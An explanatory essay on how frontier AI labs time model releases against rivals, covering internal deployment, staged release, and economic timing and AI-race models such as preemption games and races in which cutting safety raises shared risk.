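# Timing AI model releases against rivals: whether frontier labs can delay a launch, and how release order shapes competition

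## What a release is, and how a lab can time one against a rival

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The best known are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). They sell access to their models, often to the same customers, and each must decide when to release a new one. That decision depends largely on whether the model works, whether it is safe enough and whether the lab has the chips to run it, but it also depends on competition. A lab that expects a rival to launch next month may release its own model sooner, delay it to make improvements, or keep to its original schedule.

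"Delay" can mean holding back a finished model, releasing it to only some users, or slowing development by training the next model later. A lab can do any of these without the others. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to a small set of cybersecurity partners and said it had no plan to sell it generally, because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself, as Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues recount in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). This restricted access to the model but did not oblige Anthropic to train its next one any later.

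By late 2026 the leading labs' models were close in capability. In October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one scale, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was just behind (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates that the leading developers make four to six releases a year, and finds that the leader's frontier release comes a median of one week after a rival's. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people inside the companies are arguing about whether to release such models at all.

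### From training run to general release

Pretraining gives a model its broad base of knowledge. Developers feed it billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts. A lab can postpone the start of a run, which delays everything after it. Anthropic did this in 2026, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported it only because the chief executive chose to disclose it. Rivals and customers ordinarily see nothing of this stage, and labs have reason to keep it hidden. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) want labs to publish more about the models they use internally, but concede that the details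 could alert competitors to a new pretraining run well before release. News that a lab had moved much of its computing power to internal work might also push competitors to speed up their own.

Later training turns the raw model into something useful. Developers show it good examples, reward good outputs and penalise bad ones, alternating between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. This process has no fixed end point, so a lab can extend it by a few weeks or cut it short, and outsiders cannot tell which it has done.

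Testing for danger overlaps with this. A lab's safety framework, its published rules on which capabilities require which safeguards before further training or release, may force an unplanned delay at this stage. The length of the stage varies. Delaney and colleagues give GPT-4 about six months of internal use and safety testing and GPT-5 three weeks. But three weeks is how long the outside evaluator METR had access to GPT-5, and OpenAI's own testing may have run longer, so the gap may be smaller than these figures suggest. Some customers also try models before launch. The Bank of New York was testing GPT-5.5 in the weeks before its April 2026 launch, alongside early versions of rivals' models, as Goldman reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates* (2026). Such a customer may know more about the coming launches than the labs know about each other's.

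Internal deployment is a lab's own use of a model that it has not released. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect it to grow, because a model that can do AI research may be worth more to the lab in internal use than on sale, and because withholding it keeps it from competitors. Anthropic was using Mythos Preview internally from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the public heard of it. Labs can delay internal deployment too. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) quotes Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days after training before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, and dismisses the period as far too short.

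Rivals see very little of a lab's internal deployment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative about how far AI was speeding up the company's research, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". The deployment lag is the time between a lab having a capability and rivals being able to see it in a release. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes this lag in a formal model of AI races.

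Labs may never release some of their models. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed the question expected labs to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected public release. One described a middle course in which a lab trains a large model, never releases it, and sells cheaper models that learned from its outputs. If labs behave this way, rivals can learn from a launch what a lab is willing to sell, but not much about what it has built.

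A lab's first public step in releasing a model is to announce it, which can happen before customers can use it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) separates the announcement date from three others: when the lab offers hosted access (use of the model on the lab's own computers), when it publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which others can use to run it themselves), and when people actually put the model to use. The gaps can be long. OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2 264 days after announcing it in 2019, whereas the weights of the Chinese model Kimi K3 came out eleven days after its announcement.

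Under limited access, a lab offers the model to selected users or in a restricted form. Rivals can read published test scores and user reports, but they cannot freely try the model. General release makes the model available to any paying or free user, so competitors can probe it at length and perhaps train their own models on its outputs. The lab can still withdraw a hosted model or tighten its safeguards, but it cannot recall published weights.

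### Five timing moves

If a lab learns that a rival will launch in three weeks, its most obvious move is to preempt the rival by releasing first. This works only if the lab's model is nearly finished, and the lab will most likely have to cut later training or testing to save the time.

To release on the same day as a rival, a lab needs a finished model in reserve and staff ready to publish it at short notice. The rival then never has the news coverage or the comparison tables to itself. The lab can also keep improving its model until the rival releases its own, so quality may suffer less than with an early release.

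A lab that waits gives up the current launch window in the hope of releasing a better model. It gets more training time, learns what score it has to beat, and sees what goes wrong for the rival. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that firms may hold back in order to learn from a rival's experience while the rival bears the consequences. While the lab waits, customers may sign contracts with the rival.

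Preannouncement means describing a product publicly before customers can use it. A lab does this to get buyers to wait. It takes few resources and no finished model, but the rival also learns what is coming, and a lab that misses its date will have a harder time convincing buyers with its next announcement.

Finally, a lab can choose a staged release, giving selected users access first and opening the model more widely later, if at all. There are good safety reasons to do this. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) model a lab that gives cyber defenders access before attackers can get it, and weighs the protection this provides against the losses from delaying the full release. But a staged release also lets a lab show that it has the strongest model without the expense and risk of serving everyone, and outsiders can't tell this motive from the safety one.

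### What counts as countering a rival, and what a lab can do

Countering a launch usually means winning customers and attention that the rival would otherwise have had, but it is unclear whether AI launches take customers from anyone. The Smith School of Business (2026) describes a study of worldwide phone-app use from May 2023 through December 2025 in which every major model release enlarged the whole market, with little evidence that one company's gains were another's losses. Phone-app use is weak evidence of how companies choose a supplier, though, and that is where Goldman sees the fiercest competition.

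Safety researchers usually use "countering a rival" differently, to mean getting it and the rest of the field to slow down or take more care. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls for "pacing", which means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting training. In a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that a lab leading the market has more power to pull others towards responsible practices, but admits that leading also speeds up the field.

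So a move can succeed in one sense and fail in the other. An early release might dominate the news but also make rivals hurry. A silent delay might do nothing, since rivals can't respond to a delay they don't know about. If the lab announces the delay, it might just lose customers to them.

Whether a lab "can" delay a release is also ambiguous, since it may mean that a delay is technically possible or that the lab can afford one. Postponing is nearly always technically possible, while bringing a release forward is possible only if the model already works. A lab that shelves a finished model has paid for the training and earns nothing from sales, though it may still gain from using the model internally. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a good part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. This is some evidence that a leading lab can survive such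 choices, but Amodei, as Anthropic's CEO, has a strong interest in saying so.

A lab that decides alone to wait is in a different legal position from several labs that agree to wait together, and Amodei describes some forms of coordination as legally challenging without government support. A government may also make the decision for the labs. In August 2026, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) described a White House plan to vet frontier models before wide release. Anthropic and OpenAI were already holding models back at the time, with no formal agreement between them. Siegler thinks it is still a race, whatever the labs prefer to call it. This is race framing, which describes AI development as a contest in which being first decides the outcome. A lab that accepts this framing will find any delay hard to justify.

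### Evidence of a lab's motive

Labs seldom explain why they chose a release date, so claims that a lab timed one launch in response to another rest on evidence of very uneven quality. The best evidence is a statement or document from the lab itself, which can be self-serving, but others can hold the lab to it. Accounts from named insiders are the next best, because these people stake their reputations on what they describe, although they may have seen only part of the decision.

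Anonymous sources are weaker evidence because nobody outside the newsroom can judge what they knew or wanted, though having many of them helps somewhat. Mills cites more than two dozen people for the claim that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. On-the-record statements from company spokespeople in the same article support only the narrower claims that OpenAI's new safety requirements could slow its releases and that Anthropic had delayed pretraining for the sake of security, so they don't corroborate the anonymous claim.

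Timing alone is the weakest evidence that a lab scheduled a release against a rival, because labs release so often that some launches will fall in the same week by chance. If two rivals each release five times a year, on dates unrelated to a given lab's plans, about one in three of that lab's releases will still fall within seven days of a rival's.

### First movers, second movers and equilibrium

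A first-mover advantage is the extra gain from releasing before a rival, for instance because early customers stay. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) expresses it as a number, κ (kappa). Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize against a given rival by *e*^κ, where *e* is about 2.718. For two otherwise equal labs, a month's lead moves their chances from 50–50 to roughly 52–48 if κ is 0.1, and to 73–27 if κ is 1. A small κ fits a market in which customers switch easily, while a very large κ means that whoever releases first almost certainly wins.

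A second-mover advantage is the extra gain from releasing after a rival, such as a better product or knowledge of the rival's product. First-mover and second-mover advantages can exist in the same market, so the choice of when to release depends on which is larger.

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can illustrate this. Suppose labs A and B each have a working model and must decide whether to release it now or later, without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs are invented, with A's listed first in each pair, and higher numbers are better.

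| | B releases now | B releases later |
|---|---|---|
| **A releases now** | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |
| **A releases later** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

A's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what B does. If B releases now, A gets 2 by releasing now and 1 by waiting. If B waits, A gets 4 by releasing now and 3 by waiting. A therefore does better by releasing now in either case, and so does B. Both releasing now is an equilibrium, a set of choices in which each is a best response to the other. Both labs would prefer that both wait, but neither can bring that about alone, because a lab that waits while the other releases drops from 2 to 1.

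That result depends on the payoffs. If the second-mover advantage is large, so that a lab that lets its rival go first gets 3 instead of 1, the best response to a rival's launch is to wait, and there are two equilibria, each with one lab leading and the other following. If the follower still gets 1 but customers switch so easily that a lab going first alone gets only 2 instead of 4, the best response is to copy the rival. Both releasing now and both waiting are then equilibria, and each lab's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In this last case a believable public promise to wait could change what the rival does, whereas in the original table the rival releases now regardless.

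Real labs also face this choice again every few weeks, and sometimes it has no stable answer. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* models a game in which each lab decides every month whether to release a new version or let its current one age. When a release costs 0.4 to 0.8 percent of annual revenue, the game has an equilibrium in which each lab releases four to six times a year, about as often as the leading developers do. When a release costs 1 to 3 percent, the labs' best responses cycle, because one lab's best response to its rival's plan changes the rival's best plan, which then changes the first lab's again.

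## Timing models: when going first pays and when waiting does

In the games above, each lab could release either now or later. A lab that can choose any date must also decide how long to wait, and the risk that a rival will release first may force it to move sooner than it would like. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, mostly for firms deciding when to adopt a new machine or production process. The same reasoning applies to product launches, because in both cases waiting brings a better or cheaper result, while going first brings some time without competition.

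### Why firms that would both rather wait may move early

Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, built the model that most later work starts from. Two firms can each adopt a new technology once. The cost of adopting falls over time, which gives each firm a reason to wait, but the first to adopt earns extra profit until its rival catches up. Each firm sees immediately when the other adopts, and neither can commit to a date in advance.

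Solving such a game starts from the end. Once one firm (the leader) has adopted, the other (the follower) no longer has to race, so it picks the date that suits it best, which is late, when adopting has become cheap. Both firms can foresee this, so for any date *t* each can work out *L*(*t*), what it would earn by leading at that date, and *F*(*t*), what it would earn by following a rival that led at that date. At first *L* is below *F* because adopting is still too expensive. Later *L* rises above *F* and keeps rising for a while.

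Suppose both firms plan to adopt on the date when leading pays most. Only one can lead, so each does better by going a day earlier. The rival can work this out too, and go a day before that. The undercutting continues until the firms reach the date at which *L* and *F* cross, where the threat of being overtaken has removed the whole gain from going first and leading pays no more than following. In Steg's restatement in *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time* (2016), one firm adopts at that date and the other waits for its own best date, with each firm equally likely to go first.

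The result depends on firms being unable to commit to a date. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002), a survey of this literature, contrasts it with an earlier model by Jennifer Reinganum, in which both firms fix their dates at the outset and cannot react to each other. One firm still goes early and the other late, but the early one earns more because its rival can't change its date to get in front. AI labs are closer to the firms that cannot commit. A lab sees a rival's launch the same day and can respond, and little stops it from launching before a date it has announced.

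Fudenberg and Tirole also found an exception in which, if the gain from going first is small enough, both firms adopting late at the same time is an equilibrium too. By then a follower has little reason to wait, so it would respond to a surprise adoption immediately and leave the leader almost no time alone. The early race remains an equilibrium, as in the earlier game where each lab did best to copy its rival. Steg adds possibilities in which the firms aim for a late joint date, but each thinks there is a small chance at every moment that the other will adopt before then.

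### A release race with numbers

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, applies this reasoning to two labs developing rival models. A lab that releases at time *t* earns

payoff = *e*^(−*rt*) × *q*(*t*) × share

The first term is the discount, which makes later profits worth less. The second is the model's quality, which improves as long as the lab keeps working on it. The share is α for the lab that releases first and 1−α for the other, where α is between one half and one. If they release at the same time, each gets half.

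In the worked example, quality is *q*(*t*) = 1−*e*^(−γ*t*), which rises towards 1 at a slowing rate. Setting γ = 0.2 and *r* = 0.02 a month keeps the ratio that Qi uses and gives answers in months. With these values, the gap between a model's quality and 1 shrinks by about 18 percent each month, and a month's delay reduces the value of the profits by 2 percent.

A lab with no rival should wait until its model's percentage rate of improvement falls to the discount rate. The optimal wait is (1/γ) × ln((γ+*r*)/*r*), or 5 × ln 11, which is 12.0 months. The model's quality is then 0.91, and the whole market is worth 0.715, on a scale where 1 is the value of a perfect model released today.

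With a rival in the market and α = 0.6, two labs that both release at month 12 each get half of 0.715, or 0.358. If one lab releases at month 11 instead, it gets 60 percent of a market worth almost as much, or 0.428. Its rival would rather release at month 10, for 0.425, than take the follower's share. Even at month 6, the leader would get 0.372, still more than from a joint release at month 12.

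The follower's best reply is the same whenever the leader moved. It will get 40 percent of the market in any case, so it faces the lone lab's problem with every payoff scaled down by the same factor, and month 12 is still the best date. It earns 0.4 × 0.715, or 0.286. The undercutting therefore stops when leading is also worth 0.286:

0.6 × *e*^(−0.02*t*) × (1−*e*^(−0.2*t*)) = 0.286

The solution is 3.6 months. At month 3 leading would bring only 0.255, and each lab would prefer to follow. The same calculation for other values of α gives these results:

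| First lab's share (α) | First release | Quality at first release | Second release | Each lab earns | Loss compared with both waiting until month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 5.2 months | 0.65 | 12 months | 0.322 | 10% |
| 0.60 | 3.6 months | 0.51 | 12 months | 0.286 | 20% |
| 0.70 | 1.9 months | 0.32 | 12 months | 0.215 | 40% |

The two labs earn the same in every row, even though one has a head start of many months and a larger market share. A bigger reward for going first also reduces what both labs earn, because they compete for it by releasing worse models.

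### Problems with the example

Qi says that both labs release at the early date. This can't be right, because with α = 0.6 a joint release at 3.6 months would give each lab half the market and a payoff of 0.238, and either could get 0.286 by waiting until month 12. One of Qi's own lemmas also rules out a joint release before month 12, since each lab would gain by releasing a moment sooner. The appendix mentions only in passing that the labs might randomise. The consistent reading is Steg's, in which one lab releases first and the other follows much later. In the example, the two launches are then 7 to 10 months apart, so Qi's prediction that launches will cluster does not follow from it. Qi's policy results, which favour minimum quality standards over compulsory waiting periods, assume the same joint release.

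The model also gives a lab the same 60 percent whether it is ahead by a year or by an hour, so undercutting is always worthwhile. *Innovation in a generalized timing game* (Smirnov and Wait, 2013) includes an example with a more gradual advantage. The first firm's share starts at half and grows the longer it has the market to itself, reaching about 70 percent after one period. If AI customers behave like this, a lead of a day or two is worth very little, especially if the rival has a finished model and can respond at once. It would then be possible again for both labs to wait, but not guaranteed, since Smirnov and Wait's example still ends in a race.

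On the other hand, the leader in Qi's model gets only 60 percent of the market even in the months when nobody else is selling. If revenue comes in evenly over time and the leader has all of it until month 12, the first release comes at 3.1 months instead of 3.6. So this simplification slightly overstates how long the labs would wait.

The logic of preemption seems to imply that a lab which develops faster than its rival can release later than it could against an equal, although Qi argues that it will release even earlier. If the rival develops at half the speed (γ = 0.1) and α stays at 0.6, the rival would follow at about month 18, and it prefers following to leading until month 5.7. The faster lab can work this out, so it has no reason to release before then. Under Qi's formula it would release at month 2.6, but it would earn over 50 percent more by waiting until just before month 5.7. An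 equal rival would have forced a release at month 3.6. So a lab that is clearly ahead has more room to delay, provided it knows that it is ahead.

The effect of adding more labs depends on what share the first lab is assumed to keep. Qi finds that each extra competitor brings the first release forward. With three labs, α = 0.6 and the two followers splitting the remaining 40 percent, the first release comes at 1.4 months. This assumes the first lab keeps 60 percent however many rivals it has. If it instead outsells each rival by three to two, the shares are roughly 43, 29 and 29 percent, and the first release stays at 3.6 months. Fudenberg and Tirole had already shown that their equal-earnings result does not always hold for more than two firms.

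Finally, Qi assumes that harm falls as quality rises, down to zero for a perfect model, so every extra month of work makes the release safer. This is reasonable if the extra month goes into fixing faults, but much less so if it makes the model better at finding software vulnerabilities.

### When the follower does better

The most important assumption is that the follower's market share is fixed. When α is 0.6, the second lab releases a model of quality 0.91 against the leader's 0.51, and still gets only 40 percent of the customers. This is a strange assumption for AI models, since many companies can switch between them by changing a few lines of code, though it might hold for a product that people find very hard to give up.

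Suppose instead that the labs' shares depend on both order and quality, with the first lab getting

α*q*₁ / (α*q*₁ + (1−α)*q*₂)

where *q*₁ is the quality of its model and *q*₂ the quality of the follower's. When the models are equally good, the first lab gets α as before. But a lab that released at 3.6 months would now end up with 45 percent of the market and earn 0.215. Its rival, releasing near month 14, would earn 0.390. Neither lab wants to lead on those terms, and the first release moves back to 6.2 months. For α = 0.55 it moves from 5.2 months to 8.1, and for α = 0.7 from 1.9 to 4.1.

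Customers may respond more sharply than this. If a model that is 10 percent better attracts about 60 percent more of them, instead of 10 percent more, the first release with α = 0.6 comes at 10.9 months, almost as late as a lone lab would choose. If being first brings no advantage of its own (α = 0.5), the follower does at least as well as the leader at every date, even under the milder formula. The race then becomes a waiting game in which each lab would like the other to go first, and neither releases until about month 14, two months later than a lab with no competition would.

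*Better Late than Early* (Dutta, Lach and Rustichini, 1993) shows that the second firm to launch can earn more than the first. In its model, quality rises at a constant rate, and once both firms are selling, their profits depend on the quality gap between their products. The follower waits the same length of time after the leader's launch whenever that launch happens, so the leader can't narrow the gap by delaying. The outcome depends on whether the leader's payoff peaks before or after it crosses the follower's. If the crossing comes first, the firms race to launch at that date, when leading and following pay equally. If the peak comes first, following pays more even at the best date for leading, so neither firm tries to go first. One firm launches a lower-quality product and has a temporary monopoly, while the other keeps developing and earns more over its product's life. In the paper's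 example, this happens only if buyers differ enough in how much they value quality, because then both firms can sell without a price war.

Smirnov and Wait give a rule that covers both outcomes. It applies as long as the leader's payoff at the very start is no higher than the follower's and the follower's payoff never rises when the leader waits longer. The first release comes when the lower of the two payoffs is at its highest, or at the earliest such date if there are several. In Qi's example with α = 0.6, the leader's payoff is lower until month 3.6 and the follower's constant payoff of 0.286 is lower for months afterwards, so the rule again puts the first release at 3.6 months.

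Development cost also helps determine whether firms race to launch first or wait for a rival to do so. In *Second-Mover Advantages in Dynamic Quality Competition*, Hoppe-Wewetzer and Lehmann-Grube (2001) extended the work of Dutta and colleagues and found a race when improving quality is cheap and a waiting game when it is expensive. The follower's advantage grows steadily with the cost. In a more general treatment, *Innovation timing games*, Hoppe and Lehmann-Grube (2005) found the same split for new products, but a waiting game for new production processes whatever the development cost.

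Whether a lab is in a race or a waiting game depends on the cost of improving its product before launch, not the very high total cost of developing frontier AI. A lab with a working model has already paid for pretraining, and a few more weeks of later training may be cheap by comparison, so a lab deciding whether to polish such a model is probably in a race. It may be in something like a waiting game if it is deciding whether to train a much larger model before its next launch.

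A follower can also gain by learning from the first mover. Hoppe describes a model by Mariotti in which the first firm to adopt a technology reveals to the others how good it is. Each firm therefore prefers that another go first, even though it loses profits while it waits. There is some chance that no firm ever adopts. In a variant by Kapur, the first adoption reveals only part of the technology's value, so the remaining firms start a new waiting contest each time one of them adopts. An AI lab that waits for this reason learns something useful only if its own model is similar enough to its rival's.

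Even if two labs would both rather follow, one of them has to lead. Dutta and colleagues consider an established firm whose new product will take sales from its old one, competing with a newcomer that has no old product to protect. The established firm launches first, even though it has more to lose, and earns less from the new product than the newcomer does. If the newcomer let its own best launch date pass, the established firm would conclude that the newcomer meant to follow, and would do better to lead than to keep waiting. The exception is when the established firm's profits from its old product are so large that the newcomer can't force it to launch first. All the leading AI labs have older models on sale, and the one with the least to lose from replacing them may be best placed to wait.

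In nearly all of these models, each firm releases one product and never improves it. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that repeated innovation is harder to analyse. When labs release several models a year, a later lab's model stays superior to an earlier lab's for only a few months. This weakens both kinds of advantage and makes the time lost by waiting more important.

### A finished model and a rival due in four weeks

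Suppose a lab has a finished model and knows that a rival will launch in four weeks. In 16 weeks a newer generation will make both models obsolete. If the lab releases now, it earns 10 a week (in any unit of money) while it has the market to itself, and 6 a week once the rival arrives. Over the 16 weeks it earns

4 × 10 + 12 × 6 = 112

The lab could instead spend the time improving the model and release it two weeks after the rival's. That leaves ten weeks of sales, so the delay pays only if the improved model earns more than 112/10, or 11.2, a week. This is 87 percent more than the unimproved model would earn against the same rival, and more than the unimproved model would earn with no rival.

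Six weeks of extra work seldom improves a model that much. In Qi's example, it raises quality by 29 percent for a model that has had three months of development and by about 2 percent for one that has had a year. Either gain would be enough only if sales responded very strongly to quality, which they might if the extra work took the model from slightly worse than the rival's to clearly better.

The break-even figure depends heavily on how long a generation lasts:

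| Weeks until the next generation | Earned by releasing now | Weeks of sales after the delay | Weekly earnings needed for the delay to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 328 | 46 | 7.1 |
| 26 | 172 | 20 | 8.6 |
| 16 | 112 | 10 | 11.2 |
| 13 | 94 | 7 | 13.4 |
| 9 | 70 | 3 | 23.3 |

If models stayed current for a year, an improvement of less than a fifth in weekly earnings would justify the wait. The leading developers release four to six times a year, which corresponds roughly to the last two rows, where the model would have to earn two to four times as much a week. When generations are this short, it usually makes more sense to release the current model and put the improvements into the next one.

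Waiting looks better if we count what the lab's older model earns in the meantime. If that is 3 a week for the six weeks, the break-even figure in the 16-week case falls from 11.2 to 9.4. Waiting only until the rival's launch day also lowers the figure, because the lab then has 12 weeks of sales and needs 9.3 a week. Waiting looks worse if early customers tend to stay. If releasing now brings in 8 a week instead of 6 after the rival arrives, a lab that waits needs 13.6 a week to break even.

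The rival may also be late. If the rival launches four weeks late and the lab still follows two weeks later, the lab has only six weeks of sales left and has given up eight weeks alone in the market. It would then need 21.3 a week. A lab that wants to delay would therefore do better to set its own date than to tie it to a rival's.

### Keeping a finished model in reserve

Another argument for delay, which applies mainly to a lab that is already ahead, is that it can discourage rivals from investing. Suppose the leading lab has the best model on the market and has finished a better one that it hasn't released. A challenger is considering spending $10 billion on a model that would beat the public one. If it does, the leader can release its reserve model the week the challenger launches and cut prices, leaving the challenger with an expensive second-best product. A challenger that foresees this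 may not start. The leader then keeps its position, and because it releases new models less often, its rivals have fewer new models to match.

The leader may lose very little revenue by keeping a better model in reserve. If it already has most of the customers, the new model would mainly replace sales of its existing one. The threat to release the reserve if a challenger launches is also believable up to a point, because doing so would then be in the leader's interest.

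In a patent race, firms compete to make a discovery first. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues show in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that even a tiny head start can make rivals give up if they can only catch up step by step, because the leader can see them coming and stay in front. If a rival can jump straight into the lead, a tiny head start no longer deters it.

Leapfrogging seems quite possible in AI because the top labs are so close that one new training method or very large training run could put any of them in front. A reserve model deters only challengers who expect to end up behind it, and a lab about to try something new has no particular reason to expect that.

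The challenger also has to believe that the reserve exists. Say its $10 billion investment would bring in $15 billion if its model were the best available, but only $4 billion if the leader responded with something better. The investment is then worthwhile unless the challenger thinks the chance of such a response is above 45 percent. A secret reserve does not raise that estimate. The leader could publish test results, as labs sometimes do for models they are not selling, but this shows rivals what is achievable and gives them a target. It could also make them hurry instead of deterring them.

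A model held back because it is dangerous is not much of a commercial threat, since the lab would have to release something it considers unsafe to carry the threat out. Mills reports that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt whether their strongest models can be released safely, which suggests that some of today's unreleased models are of this kind. A lab might release such a model anyway if a challenger appeared, and holding it in reserve would then have postponed the danger without reducing it.

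Some challengers would not be deterred even by a reserve they fully believed in. A government that wants a model under its own control may not care whether that model is the best. Qi considers a trailing company that gives its model away to weaken the leader's hold on customers and to profit from its own other businesses. Qi offers this as an explanation of why Meta released its Llama models openly. In Qi's model, the prospect of such a release also makes the leader launch sooner, to earn what it can before the free alternative arrives.

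A model held in reserve goes out of date as quickly as any other. One that would beat every challenger in January may beat none by June, so the leader has to keep training replacements about as fast as it would if it were releasing them. Holding models back therefore delays public access but gives the leader no reason to slow development, and the lag between development and deployment may grow.

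## Models of races in which haste endangers everyone

In the timing models above, the harm from releasing too early is mostly lost profit for the lab that does it. Many people in AI fear a larger harm, in which a hasty lab causes a disaster that hurts its careful rivals just as badly. Waiting then protects a lab much less, because it still bears whatever risk its rival takes. Most models of this problem concern the race to build a very powerful AI, not the date of an ordinary product launch. They still matter for launches, because rivals can learn from a launch how far a lab has got, and a lab in a hurry can save time by cutting safety work.

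### Cutting safety to get ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of the trade-off between speed and safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works is equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster for everyone.

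A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the second team can overtake it only by going below 0.2. The second team would then have at most a 0.2 chance of a payoff of 1. If it lets the leader win, it has a 0.4 chance of a payoff of 0.5, which is also worth 0.2, so it has no reason to overtake. It would have a reason if the leader were any more cautious. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 would halve the leader's safety level, and if the teams are exactly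 level, the winner takes no precautions.

The danger also depends on what the teams know. Armstrong and colleagues compare teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Range of capability (μ) | Nobody's capability known | Only own known | Everyone's known |
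|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When everyone's capability is public, the winner takes big risks whenever the runner-up is close behind. This happens more often than all the teams being weak, so public knowledge is usually more dangerous than private knowledge. The third row is an exception because public knowledge is safer when μ is small, so that skimping on safety counts for more than skill, and enmity is moderate.

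### What rivals learn from a launch

These results depend on the assumption that the highest score always wins, whereas real races involve more luck. Under that assumption, when two teams are nearly level, a tiny cut in safety can turn a certain loss into a certain win.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for this in a model of two states. How much a lead improves a state's odds of winning depends on *m*, the decisiveness of the race, which plays much the same role as κ in the commercial contest described earlier. At *m* = 6, a state with a lead of 0.1 has a 65 percent chance of winning, and one with a lead of 0.5 has a 95 percent chance. In an example with high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* is above about 6. In less decisive races, public knowledge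 is safer because rivals who learn they are far apart compete less, and those who learn they are close gain little by cutting corners.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with Cold War examples. The Soviet Union's launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957 showed the United States that it was narrowly behind, and the Americans hurried their own satellite into orbit within four months. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev also boasted about his long-range missiles without offering proof. American planners overestimated the Soviet arsenal and began a huge build-up. By 1961 the Soviet Union had four such missiles and the United States had 40. The cases fit the model, but they are weak evidence for it because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations.

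When an AI lab launches a model and publishes its test scores, rivals learn roughly how far ahead or behind they are. This knowledge should do little harm if customers switch easily and another launch will follow in a few weeks, because being first then decides little. It is more dangerous if labs believe that the first to reach some level of capability will win everything, because a close launch might persuade a rival that cutting a few weeks of safety testing could decide the race. Secrecy is also dangerous, since a lab that can't see its rivals' progress may imagine that they are further ahead than they are.

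### When two labs can slow down together

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but said it would be very hard to enforce. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) open *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask why coordination is hard if both sides want it. Their second paper on the subject, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, comes closer to the choice labs face because its firms can speed up and slow down as often as they like.

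In that model, two firms each choose a development speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. Safety research, which neither firm controls, raises a safety threshold at a constant rate *g*, between 0 and 1. No disaster can occur while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm exceeds it, a disaster may occur at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, or the rate at which disasters occur, may grow as capability gets further ahead of safety. Pacing means developing at speed *g*, so that capability rises at the same rate as the threshold.

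A firm's profits grow at a rate of α times its own speed minus β times its rival's, where α is larger than β. A firm's speed is 1 if it races and *g* if it paces, so profits grow at α − β when both firms race and at *g*(α − β) when both pace.

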